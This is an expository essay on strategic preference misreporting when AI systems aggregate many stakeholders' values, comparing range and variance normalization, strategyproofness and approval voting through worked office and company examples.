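# Strategic preference misreporting when AI systems aggregate many stakeholders' values

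## The problem of putting different people's preferences on one scale

Strategic misreporting means giving a false account of one's preferences to get a better result from a collective decision. Voters do it when they pass over their favorite candidate for one who can win, and buyers do it when they play down how much they want a house. AI systems that serve many people are open to it too. When those people disagree, the system still has to behave in some way, so its designers need a way to weigh one person's wishes against another's. This requires a common scale, and people who understand the scale may get a better result by answering inaccurately than by answering honestly.

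A stakeholder is any person, group or subagent whose preferences the designers want the system to take into account. A subagent is a program that acts for someone, or for one goal inside a larger system. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone an AI system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public. They say that some groups may deserve more weight than others at a given stage of development, and they want a democratic process to decide how much.

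### What goes in and what comes out

Stakeholders can express their preferences by rating an answer with a number, picking the better of two answers to the same question, or writing the answer they want. They can also state their values in prose, which developers may turn into a "constitution", a list of principles that they train a model to follow. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparisons between answers are the typical input in standard training. It treats a constitution as a product of aggregation too, since somebody has to reconcile different people's principles to write one.

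In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual training method, developers pool many people's comparisons of answers and fit a reward model to them. A reward model is a program that gives every possible answer a single score. The developers then train one language model to produce answers that score well. Halpern and colleagues point out that this procedure treats the people who supply the judgments as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. If the disagreements are real, the procedure still reduces them to one score per answer. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, accordingly describe the loss function, the formula that training minimizes, as an implicit rule for combining preferences.

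Comparisons also don't record how strongly people feel. If half of a population picks one answer and half picks the other, everyone may be nearly indifferent, or two camps may feel strongly in opposite directions. With one comparison per person, the data look the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues describe partial remedies. Two comparisons per person can be enough to recover the missing information under some assumptions about how preferences are structured, and response times also contain some of it.

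Two surveys from 2026 show that researchers now often treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, as a problem of aggregation. Halpern and colleagues use social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review 70 works on models that represent disagreement instead of averaging it away, and they argue that any claim of success must state whose preferences define it. In their hypothetical example, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of an equally large group favour an option. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the population average exactly.

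Developers can avoid part of the problem by tuning the system differently for each user. This works for the tone of a chat, but not for a single decision that affects many people. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its methods with data on how people would allocate donor kidneys and distribute charitable food, where one person's gain can be another's loss. As AI systems make more such decisions, their designers have to choose an aggregation method or accept whichever one is built into the training procedure.

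### Three people and one assistant

Take a small office where Ada, Ben and Chloe share an AI assistant that books travel, answers mail and orders supplies. They must settle on one of three policies for it. Under policy A the assistant acts on its own and reports afterwards. Under B it asks before it spends money or does something it cannot undo. Under C it asks before every step. Their true preferences look like this:

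| Stakeholder | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each row is a utility function, a set of numbers that represents one person's preferences over outcomes and over gambles among them. The person prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the numbers for its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. So Ada's 0.6 means that she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of A and a 40 percent chance of C. Ben is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of C and a 30 percent chance of A. Chloe is indifferent between B and an even chance of A or C.

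The zeros and ones have no such meaning. If we multiply Ben's numbers by 10 and subtract 5, his row becomes −5, 2, 5. Policy B still lies seven tenths of the way from his worst outcome to his best, so he would make the same choice between any two gambles. *Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) gives the general result. If U represents someone's preferences over gambles, then V represents them in the same way if and only if V = αU + β, where α is any positive number and β is any number. The constant β moves the zero point, and α changes the unit.

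This freedom is harmless for one person, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, but it matters a great deal when comparing two people. If the office moves from B to A, Ada gains 0.4 and Ben loses 0.7, which seems to show that Ben minds the change more than Ada wants it. If Ben's row is instead written as 0, 0.07, 0.1, his loss is only 0.07 and the comparison reverses. Both versions describe his preferences equally well, and no choice between gambles by Ada or Ben would tell an observer which to use. The claim that Ben minds the change more than Ada wants it is meaningful only with an added assumption about how Ben's unit relates to Ada's.

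The assumption can decide the outcome. Suppose the office adds up the three utilities for each policy and adopts the policy with the highest total, and suppose it leaves Ada's and Chloe's rows alone while it multiplies Ben's by some factor:

| Factor applied to Ben's row | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | B |
| 4 | 2 | 3.9 | 4 | C |

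Policy A wins when the factor is below 9/7 (about 1.29), B wins between 9/7 and 11/3 (about 3.67), and C wins above 11/3. Everyone's preferences are the same in every row of the table.

Moving Ben's zero point would change nothing here, because it would raise or lower all three totals by the same amount. The economist John Harsanyi explains in his encyclopedia entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008) that adding utilities requires comparing people's gains and losses, whereas favouring whoever is worst off requires comparing their levels of utility. Multiplying people's gains, as some bargaining rules do, removes the need for a common unit but makes the zero point matter.

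Economists have long disagreed about whether comparing different people's utilities means anything. Kenneth Arrow, a founder of social choice theory, wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) contrasts this with Harsanyi's opposite view. Harsanyi replied that someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert can usually form an opinion about which friend would enjoy it most, and that this opinion can be wrong and still be meaningful. He conceded that errors are more likely when the other person comes from a very different culture, and that the difficulty may be insurmountable for some cultural pleasures, which is a problem for a system with users all over the world.

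### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that adding utilities follows from modest conditions. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states three. First, each person's ranking of gambles obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, the consistency requirements that guarantee a utility function. Second, the group's ranking obeys them too. Third, the group's ranking respects the Pareto condition: if everyone finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the group, and if someone also finds it strictly better, so does the group. Under these conditions, a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ with positive weights, represents the group's ranking, but the theorem does not determine the weights.

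The office example has the same gap. Multiplying Ben's utilities by 10 and dividing his weight by 10 leaves W unchanged, so choosing weights and choosing units are a single decision. "Give everyone equal weight" therefore has no meaning until someone has fixed the units. Greaves accepts this objection and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

The theorem also assumes that everyone works with the same probabilities, and it fails when they don't, as *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes. In practice, Ada and Ben could easily disagree about how often an unsupervised assistant books the wrong flight. Harsanyi's original proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but later authors supplied sound proofs of the theorem.

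### Where a common unit can come from

The usual response is normalization, a rule that fixes the zero point and unit of every utility function so that the numbers can be added. The first table used an unstated normalization in which each person's worst policy scored 0 and best policy scored 1. Other normalizations equalize a different feature of the numbers, and the winning policy can depend on which one is used.

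Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask what would justify treating two people's units as equal. They start from a remark by the game theorists Luce and Raiffa, who saw no "outside thing" that both people could measure to relate their scales. A good can supply a common unit if every person's utility rises by exactly one whenever they receive one more unit of it. Caradonna and Raines extend this idea from physical goods to any well-defined way of shifting outcomes. They show that three well-known methods differ only in their choice of common unit: Harsanyi's sum, the sum of utilities on 0-to-1 scales, and the Nash social welfare function, which multiplies utilities. They write that choosing among several available units requires further economic or normative considerations, and they do not claim that utilities in a common unit measure how much satisfaction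 people feel.

Training on comparisons measures the strength of a preference by how consistently a person chooses. The standard statistical model, which Wojtowicz and colleagues also adopt, assumes that people choose somewhat randomly, and less so as the difference in utility grows. Under this model, someone who would pick the same answer 95 times in 100 has a utility difference about seven times as large as someone who would pick it 60 times in 100. That may be a fair approximation for some questions, but it would overstate the preferences of a careful person with mild opinions and understate those of a hasty person with strong ones.

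### Reports, rules and equilibrium

The office example has so far used true utilities, but designers can't observe these and have only reports. A report is anything a stakeholder tells or shows the system about their preferences, true or not, such as a rating, a comparison or a written demonstration. An aggregation rule is a function that takes everyone's reports and returns an outcome, or a lottery over outcomes. One such rule adds the reported utilities and adopts the policy with the highest total. If Ada, Ben and Chloe all report the numbers in the first table, this rule returns A.

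A rule is strategyproof if no stakeholder can ever gain by a false report, whatever the others report. In symbols, let f be the rule, uᵢ the true utility function of stakeholder i, and r₋ᵢ the reports of everyone else. Then f is strategyproof if

uᵢ(f(uᵢ, r₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(f(rᵢ, r₋ᵢ))

for every stakeholder i, every true uᵢ, every other report rᵢ that i could make, and every r₋ᵢ. Where the rule returns a lottery, expected utility takes the place of utility, which gives the definition that Wojtowicz and colleagues use. The condition is demanding because of all those "everys": a single profitable lie in a single unlikely situation is enough to break it. It is also silent about quality. A rule that adopts policy B whatever anyone reports is strategyproof, and useless as a way of listening to people. Impossibility theorems severely limit what better rules can achieve.

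When a rule is not strategyproof, what a stakeholder should report depends on what the others report. Ada's best response is the report that best serves her true preferences, given what Ben and Chloe report. If she does not know their reports, it is the one with the highest expected utility given her beliefs about them. The amount she would gain by giving her best response instead of an honest report measures her temptation to misreport. An and Du call this amount regret in their account of auctions designed by machine learning. A rule is strategyproof exactly when regret is zero for every stakeholder in every situation.

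A Nash equilibrium is a set of reports, one from each stakeholder, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own report. Under a strategyproof rule, honest reporting by everyone is always a Nash equilibrium, and Ada can report honestly without knowing anything about her colleagues. Under other rules, an equilibrium may contain false reports, and to reach it Ada has to guess correctly what Ben and Chloe will report.

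## How stakeholders exaggerate when every scale runs from 0 to 1

In the office example, each person's worst policy scored 0 and best policy scored 1. The name for this scale is range normalization. If u(x) is the utility that a stakeholder assigns to outcome x, the normalized utility is

(u(x) − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are that stakeholder's lowest and highest utilities over the available outcomes. The formula gives the same result whatever zero point and unit the utilities start with, so every version of Ben's row comes out as 0, 0.7, 1. It fails only for someone who is indifferent among all the outcomes, whom the system can leave out without affecting the result.

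Economists call the rule that adds these numbers and picks the highest total relative utilitarianism. Its counterpart in elections is range voting, where voters score every candidate between two fixed limits. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, treat range voting as a way to find the option with the highest normalized total if voters score honestly. They admit in a footnote that real ballots may not tell voters to give their worst candidate 0 and their best 1. Without some such instruction, they argue, asking voters to score candidates from 0 to 1 makes no sense. A form that asks people to rate a chatbot's answers from 1 to 7 has the same problem if it lacks such an instruction.

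### The case for the scale

*Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gives the best-known argument for this scale. Kenneth Arrow had proved that no acceptable rule for group decisions satisfies all of his axioms. Dhillon and Mertens weakened the axioms until exactly one rule, relative utilitarianism, satisfied them. Their main change was to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In Arrow's version, the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how each person ranks those two. This excludes strength of preference, because the evidence that Ada strongly prefers A to B has to come from comparing both with something else, such as C. Dhillon and Mertens allowed the group to use such evidence.

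Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, reach the same rule with a simpler argument. They imagine a planner who decides for the group. Suppose the planner can move some probability from Ada's worst option to her best, but must also move some from Ben's best option to his worst. If the planner is indifferent to this exchange when the two amounts are equal, and this holds for every pair of people whatever their preferences, the planner is in effect adding up utilities on 0-to-1 scales.

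Four axioms together imply that answer. The first is the Pareto condition from Harsanyi's theorem. The second is separability, under which the exchange rate between Ada and Ben depends only on their own preferences, so the planner can't give Ben extra weight because his views are unusual in the office. The third, invariance, applies to options that everyone regards as equivalent to some lottery over the others. If one person changes their mind about which lottery, the exchange rates must stay the same. When the range of possible preferences is wide enough, the planner then can't discount people for bad taste. The fourth, anonymity, makes the remaining weights equal. The proof needs at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so a three-person office would need at least 19 policies.

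Börgers and Choo present the axioms as a description of how a planner might choose and leave open whether anyone should choose that way. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and relative utilitarianism*, are more direct about the ethics. Their central axiom requires the group to be indifferent when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and nobody else cares. They measure strength on the 0-to-1 scale and call this a normative judgment, which treats people as if they all had the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not. Marchant, in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, shows that standard symmetry and separability axioms also allow a different judgment, in which the length of a person's scale depends on how many levels of preference they distinguish among the options.

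None of these arguments deals with lying, because they all start from people's true preferences.

### Ben's lie and Ada's answer

If everyone in the office reports honestly, policy A wins, which is Ben's worst outcome. His favorite, C, is far behind, but B is close to winning and he likes it much better than A. So he reports 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C.

| Reports | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
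|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | A |
| Ben reports 0, 1, 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 | B |
| Ada then reports B as 0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | A |

Ben's lie raises his true utility from 0 to 0.7. A subtler lie would also work, because any score above 0.9 for B is enough. He could report 0, 0.95 and 1, which keeps the three policies in his true order, so a check of rankings alone wouldn't detect the lie.

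Ada can undo the damage by reporting any score below 0.5 for B, and in the table she reports 0. Ben then can't improve the result for himself, because he can't raise B's total above 1.5 or C's above 1. The last row is a Nash equilibrium with the same winner as the honest reports. Ada could also have exaggerated first as a precaution, without hurting herself if the others were honest. However, anyone who reads the final reports will wrongly conclude that Ada sees no difference between B and C and that Ben likes B best.

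Ada and Ben also knew each other's numbers, but thousands of strangers rating an AI system's behavior rarely do. The economist Joel Sobel has analyzed the equilibria of relative utilitarianism when everybody misreports, but one person's best report in a large group is easier to work out.

### Why the best report sits at the ends of the scale

A single report matters only when it changes the winner. For two options i and j, let the pivot probability pᵢⱼ be the chance that a small change in one report switches the result between them, per unit of change. A stakeholder who scores i above j by rᵢ − rⱼ then has a chance of pᵢⱼ(rᵢ − rⱼ) of switching the result from j to i, and gains uᵢ − uⱼ if that happens. The expected benefit of a whole report is the sum over all pairs of options:

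Σ pᵢⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(uᵢ − uⱼ).

In this sum, the score rᵢ is multiplied by

Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ),

which contains true utilities and pivot probabilities but no reported scores. The benefit is therefore a straight line in rᵢ. If the multiplier is positive, each increase in the score helps by the same amount, and the best score is 1. If the multiplier is negative, the best score is 0. A score in between can be best only when the multiplier is exactly zero, and in that case every other score is equally good.

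The multiplier is positive when the option is better than the average of the other options, weighted by the pivot probabilities. So a strategic stakeholder sets a cut-off and gives 1 to every option above it and 0 to every option below. This is a ballot in approval voting, where voters mark as many candidates as they like and the one with the most marks wins.

Someone who has no idea which options are close can treat all pivot probabilities as equal, which makes the cut-off their own mean utility. Suppose the office grows into a company of 300, with 100 people each sharing the preferences of Ada, Ben and Chloe. Honest totals would be 200 for A, 180 for B and 100 for C. Ada's mean is 0.53 and Ben's is 0.57. Both value B above their mean, so both groups give it 1. Chloe's mean is 0.5, exactly what B is worth to her, so her group can report anything for B without loss. B gets 200 points from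 the first two groups plus whatever Chloe's group gives it, against 200 for A. B wins unless everyone in Chloe's group scores it 0, even though A has the higher true total.

Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference Intensity Representation*, generalize the argument to any rule that adds up points. They call a ballot extremal if it is neither blank nor a mixture of other permitted ballots. Two rules with the same extremal ballots, apart from a change of scale, are strategically equivalent in large elections. When scores run from 0 to 10, the extremal ballots contain only 0s and 10s, so they are approval ballots multiplied by 10. Replacing checkboxes with a fine slider therefore changes nothing if everyone votes strategically. Giving each voter a fixed budget of points doesn't prevent exaggeration either. The benefit is still linear in the points assigned, so a strategic voter does best by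 putting the whole budget on one option, as in ordinary voting for a single candidate.

This result doesn't carry over to small groups, where changing one score from 0 to 1 can move the totals past several possible ties. Suppose Ada thinks two situations are equally likely. In the first, Ben's and Chloe's reports add up to 1 for A, 1.3 for B and 0 for C. In the second, they add up to 0, 1.2 and 1.5. Ada gives A a 1 and C a 0. If she gives B more than 0.7, B beats A in the first situation, and if she gives it less than 0.3, C beats B in the second. Her honest score of 0.6 gets her A in the first and B in the second, which neither 0 nor 1 can do. An earlier working paper, *Overstating*, also concludes that voters in small electorates need not overstate, but adds that finer grades hardly change which candidates can win.

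In a system with thousands of users, the theory predicts that anyone who understands the rule and cares enough to use it will give only scores of 0 or 1. Voting experiments can test how many people do so. A person who is bad at lying could also come to hold extreme preferences sincerely, which would have the same effect on the totals.

### Options that nobody will choose

Range normalization divides every difference in a person's preferences by the distance between their best and worst outcomes, so a terrible outcome shrinks the differences among the others. Suppose someone has utilities of 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for Z, and Z is so unpopular that the real contest is between A and B. An honest report gives A a lead of only 0.1. If this person instead rates Z as equal to B, the raw numbers become 1, 0.9 and 0.9, which normalize to 1, 0 and 0, and A's lead over B grows tenfold.

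With only two serious options, this is the same report as scoring B at 0. The two reports differ once there is a third, such as an option D with a true utility of 0.95. Hiding Z then gives A, D, B and Z scores of 1, 0.5, 0 and 0. The comparisons among A, D and B are still true, because D does lie halfway between the other two. The report is false only about Z, which it rates equal to B, and the person's later behavior is unlikely to expose this because nobody will ever carry out Z. The lie backfires only if Z has a chance after all, because the person's report no longer favors B over Z.

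The trick also works at the top of the scale. Ben's favorite, C, has no chance of winning, and as long as he admits how much he likes it, his score for B can be only 0.7. If he says C is no better than B, the formula turns his scores for A, B and C into 0, 1 and 1, and B wins the office with a total of 2.1.

Whoever draws up the list of options can get a similar effect with no false reports at all. Suppose 100 people choose between A and B, and 51 of them prefer A. With two options, everyone's scores are 1 and 0, so A wins by 51 to 49. Now somebody adds Z, which all 100 people like least:

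| Group | A | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 people | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 49 people | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total for all 100 | 55.9 | 94.9 | 0 |

B now wins easily, though nobody has changed their mind about A or B and nobody wants Z. Dhillon and Mertens could answer that adding Z is informative, because it shows that the majority cares little about the choice between A and B and the minority cares a lot. But the size of the effect depends on how bad Z is. A milder Z would have left the majority with a larger gap between A and B, and A might still have won.

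### Whether approval voting is good enough

Exaggeration may not be very serious, because if it turns range voting into approval voting, the system still uses a method that has many defenders. *Strategic approval voting in a large electorate* (Laslier, 2006) gives this view good support. The model has many voters, and each vote has a small chance of going unrecorded, so no result is completely certain. Laslier proves that a rational voter in this model can approve every candidate they prefer to the expected winner, and approve the expected winner only if they prefer that candidate to the expected runner-up. This rule fits the cut-off above, because nearly all close races that involve a given candidate also involve the leader, so the leader's utility largely determines the weighted average.

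Voters who follow Laslier's rule never approve a candidate while rejecting one they like better. They also tend to elect a Condorcet winner, a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others head-to-head. If a Condorcet winner exists and has a single strongest challenger, the election has only one equilibrium, and the Condorcet winner wins it.

In the company of 300, A is the Condorcet winner. Suppose a poll shows everyone the honest totals, with A first and B second. Ada's and Chloe's groups then approve only A, while Ben's group approves B and C, so A wins with 200 approvals to 100 each for B and C. People still exaggerate, but the company now chooses its best option, which it failed to do when they were guessing.

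The reply is weaker where strength of preference matters. Laslier's voters need to know only their own rankings and the likely front-runners, so the strength of preference that the 0-to-1 scale was meant to measure does not affect the result. In the group of 100, 51 people approve A, 49 approve B, and A wins. A's true normalized total is 55.9 out of a possible 94.9, or 59 percent. If the majority cared even less and the minority even more, the figure would approach 51 percent.

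Whether this is a real loss depends on whether Z should affect the result. Without Z on the list, honest range normalization would also have chosen A, so strategic voters have only undone the influence of an option that nobody wanted. Someone who finds that influence arbitrary has little reason to worry about exaggeration, but a designer who chose the scale to register strength of preference should worry, because the scale will stop registering it in a large and well-informed group.

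There may also be no Condorcet winner. A majority can prefer A to B, another majority B to C, and a third C to A. Laslier shows that in this case every equilibrium involves a tie for first or second place. If a forecast shows a clear winner, more than half of the voters prefer some other candidate and will respond by electing that one. The result then depends on which forecast voters saw last, which gives power to whoever publishes the forecasts.

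Simulations also count against approval voting. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage compared eight voting rules on elections generated in three ways and found approval and range voting among the most vulnerable to strategy. The Hare method, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round and transfers that candidate's votes, was the least vulnerable. But his estimates measure how often voters can benefit from strategy, and a rule that is easy to manipulate may still produce tolerable winners.

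Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove that with three or more options, no rule that makes honesty everyone's best policy can guarantee 94 percent of the highest possible total of stakeholders' true normalized values, even if the rule may choose by lottery. A fair comparison should therefore not assume that some other rule could achieve that highest total.

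## When equal-variance scales reward honesty and when they do not

Under range normalization, a person can move a middling score to the top or bottom of the scale without giving anything up. Variance normalization rescales everyone's utilities to have the same spread, so a person who claims a bigger difference between two options has to accept smaller differences elsewhere.

Variance, the usual measure of spread, depends on how much each option counts. Let qᵢ be the weight of option i, with all the weights adding up to 1. Together the weights form a probability measure over the options. If m = Σ qᵢuᵢ is a stakeholder's weighted mean utility, the variance is

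σ² = Σ qᵢ(uᵢ − m)²,

and the normalized utility of option i is (uᵢ − m)/σ. Dividing by σ, the standard deviation, makes the variance 1. With a weight of one third on each policy, honest reports in the office come out like this:

| Stakeholder | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1.14 | 0.16 | −1.30 |
| Ben | −1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
| Chloe | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Total | 1.01 | 0.48 | −1.49 |

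Policy A wins, as it did on the 0-to-1 scale.

### Giving everyone an equal say

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) give the main defense of this scale in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*. They write mostly about one person who is unsure which moral theory is right and weights each theory by her credence, the probability she gives it. Her problem has the same form as the office's, with theories in place of colleagues. They propose a principle of equal say, under which theories with equal credence should have equal influence over decisions. They consider the objection that people can be treated unfairly but theories can't, which has no force when the parties are people.

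They use the principle to argue against range normalization. Sophie has 1 percent credence in an absolutist theory that forbids lying and 99 percent in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer is at her door, and a lie would save her family. The absolutist theory sorts almost every option into permitted or forbidden, so the gap between lying and telling the truth spans its whole scale. Range normalization makes that gap equal to the whole utilitarian scale, of which one family's survival is a minute fraction. Sophie must therefore tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only 0.000001 percent.

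The absolutist theory is an example of what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call a bipolar theory, with options clustered at two levels. An outlier theory treats most options as roughly equal but has a few extremely good and extremely bad ones. People's preferences can have these shapes too. Suppose there are 100 equally weighted options. If one person finds half of them fine and half unacceptable, variance normalization puts the two halves 2 units apart. If a second person finds 98 middling, one wonderful and one terrible, it puts the best and worst about 14 units apart. Range normalization would put both people's extremes 1 unit apart. The second person would then have less influence over a choice between a middling option and an extreme one than the first person has over a choice between a fine option and an unacceptable one.

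Another statistical scale, mean-max normalization, equalizes the distance between each person's mean and their best option. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli raised it to show that range normalization is arbitrary, a point Amartya Sen had made earlier with a scale equivalent to using the mean and the worst option. Mean-max treats opposite preferences unequally. With 100 equally weighted options, someone who dislikes one option and likes the other 99 gets a gap of 100 between the liked and disliked options, while someone who likes one and dislikes 99 gets a gap of about 1. Variance normalization gives both a gap of about 10. Mean-max also rewards a simple lie. If Ben claims to like B as much as C, the gap he puts between B and A grows from 1.6 to 3, and B wins the office.

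Such cases don't single out variance normalization, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add two formal arguments. One treats a utility function over n options as a point with n coordinates. A flat function, which gives every option the same value, has no influence on the decision, so the distance from a person's function to the nearest flat one can measure their influence. If this is straight-line distance, equal influence means equal variance. If it is the largest difference in any one coordinate, equal influence means equal range, and if it is the sum of the differences, equal influence means the same average distance from the median option. They concede that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice, so the argument doesn't rule out range normalization.

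In their other argument, they add a tiny amount of credence to a theory and ask how the decision changes. If only the chance of changing the decision matters, the theories should have the same mean absolute difference, the average gap between two options drawn at random. If it also matters how much better the new decision is according to the theory, they should have the same variance. The second version seems more natural to them, and it fits how a stakeholder would judge the value of a vote. The proof assumes that we don't know which options are in contention, and it takes everyone's preferences as given.

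### The condition for honest reports

In *Comparing Utilities*, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski says that variance normalization is strategyproof, meaning that no one gains by lying, if everyone agrees on the probabilities of outcomes. His intuition is that a person who pushes every score to an extreme increases their variance, so the normalization shrinks all their scores. He cites Cotton-Barratt's *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013) for the general case in favor of the method.

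The formula for a stakeholder with little influence provides a test. With pivot probabilities pᵢⱼ and true utilities u, the expected benefit of a report r, now scaled to have variance 1, is still

Σ pᵢⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)(uᵢ − uⱼ),

summed over all pairs of options. The variance of the report can also be written as a sum over pairs:

Σ qᵢqⱼ (rᵢ − rⱼ)² = 1.

Suppose each pivot probability is proportional to the product of the two options' weights, so pᵢⱼ = k·qᵢqⱼ for some constant k. The benefit then equals k times the covariance of the report and the true utilities u. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The report's standard deviation is fixed at 1, so the benefit is at most k times the standard deviation of u. An honest report reaches this limit, and if every option has a positive weight, any report with a different normalized form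 falls short of it.

When the pivot probabilities don't match the weights, the best report sets each option's distance from the report's mean in proportion to

(1/qᵢ) Σⱼ pᵢⱼ (uᵢ − uⱼ).

The sum is the same multiplier whose sign determined whether a stakeholder under range normalization should score an option 0 or 1. Here its size matters too. In the terms of *Preference Intensity Representation*, every equal-variance ballot is extremal, because a mixture of two different ones always has a variance below 1. Voters therefore have no small set of extreme ballots to choose from, unlike when scores run from 0 to 1.

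In the company of 300, people who had no idea which policies were close were likely to elect B under range normalization. Under variance normalization with equal weights, people with the same lack of information all do best by reporting honestly, and A wins by 101 to 48.

### When people know which options are close

Better information brings the lies back. Suppose that Ben, as one of the 300, thinks a tie between A and B is more likely than a tie between A and C or between B and C, and that the weights are still equal. His best reports, rewritten on a 0-to-1 scale to make them easier to compare, are as follows:

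| Likelihood of an A–B tie compared with each other tie | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same (honest report) | 0 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Twice as likely | 0 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Four times as likely | 0 | 1 | 0.81 |
| The only possible tie | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

The report in the last row also helps Ben in the three-person office if he knows what Ada and Chloe will report. It gives B a total of 1.39 and A a total of 1.14, so his second choice wins instead of his worst. Placing C exactly halfway between A and B minimizes its contribution to the variance, which allows the largest possible gap between the other two.

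Ben has less freedom to lie than he had under range normalization. His subtler lie of 0, 0.95 and 1 now leaves A ahead by 0.95 to 0.81. Any lie that works must rank B above C, so someone who knew his real ranking could catch him. Ada can also still defend herself by reporting 0 for B, which makes A win by 1.41 to 0.52.

The rule isn't strategyproof, since Ben can gain from a lie. Theorems by the philosopher Allan Gibbard rule out strategyproofness for almost every method of this kind. The Cauchy-Schwarz argument establishes the weaker result that honesty has the highest expected benefit for a person with little influence whose beliefs match the weights.

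Nor is it enough for people to share beliefs with one another. Consider 100 people who all expect a close race between A and B and think that a third option, Z, has practically no chance:

| Group | A | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 people | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 47 people | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 people | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weights are equal again. The first two groups put A and B as far apart as they can and Z in the middle, like Ben in the last row of his table. The five supporters of Z don't care who wins the expected race, so they have nothing to gain by lying about it. The normalized totals are:

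| Reports | A | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone honest | 62.7 | 62.2 | −124.9 |
| Everyone expects a race between A and B | −2.3 | −4.8 | 7.1 |

Z wins, although 95 of the 100 people consider it the worst option. The two large groups nearly cancel each other out, and neither uses any of its variance to oppose Z.

Range normalization avoids this result. Even a tiny chance that Z is in contention makes its multiplier negative for the 95 people, so they score it 0. Z then loses, with 5 points against 48 for A and 47 for B. Under variance normalization, the same tiny chance puts their best score for Z only slightly below the middle.

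People might learn to anticipate a victory by Z, but they still couldn't settle on the obvious expectation that an option hated by 95 percent of people will lose badly. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) defines an equilibrium as an election whose result justifies the voters' own view of which candidates are in contention. Z's victory fails this test because nobody expected it. Any forecast that puts Z clearly last also fails, because people who believed it would again stop opposing Z.

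Demski ended up doubtful about the method. The voting theorist Jameson Quinn had told him that voters in real elections are far from sharing beliefs about the outcome. Quinn had also warned that strategic voting is especially harmful under quadratic voting, a related system in which the cost of votes rises with the square of their number. Demski did not fully understand the reasoning, but he concluded that range normalization was probably better in practice, because strategic voters turn it into approval voting, which works fairly well. He added that a voting method should be judged by the quality of its outcomes, and that resistance to strategy is only part of that.

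The example with Z supports his conclusion for well-publicized contests between two leading options, and the company of 300 supports the opposite conclusion for cases where people know little about each other. Many people who rate an AI system's behavior are probably closer to the second situation. That may change if the developers publish running totals or an organized group works out which behaviors are nearly tied. A coordinated group also has more than a little influence, so the derivation does not apply to it.

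### Who chooses the weights

With equal weights, the outcome depends on how someone draws up the list of policies. Suppose the office manager replaces policy B with ten versions that differ only in the wording of the assistant's requests for approval, and does the same with C. The list now has 21 entries, only one of which is A. If each entry has the same weight and everyone reports honestly, a version of B wins narrowly. Ben likes B and C almost equally, so the new entries reduce his variance, and the normalization magnifies his dislike of A. This trick doesn't work on range normalization, because duplicates don't change anyone's best or worst option.

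The designers could instead choose weights that match the pivot probabilities. With three options, this is possible for any beliefs that give every tie a positive probability. For example, if a tie between A and B is four times as likely as each of the others, the weights should be 4/9 for A, 4/9 for B and 1/9 for C. With four options there are six possible ties and only four weights, so an exact match may not exist. An exact match requires the probability of an A–B tie times that of a C–D tie to equal the corresponding product for each of the other two ways to pair the options. This condition is likely to fail when two options are so similar that their totals rise and fall together, because a tie between them is then more common than the weights imply. Demski states the condition in terms of shared beliefs about each option's chance of winning, but those beliefs do not determine how likely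 the ties are.

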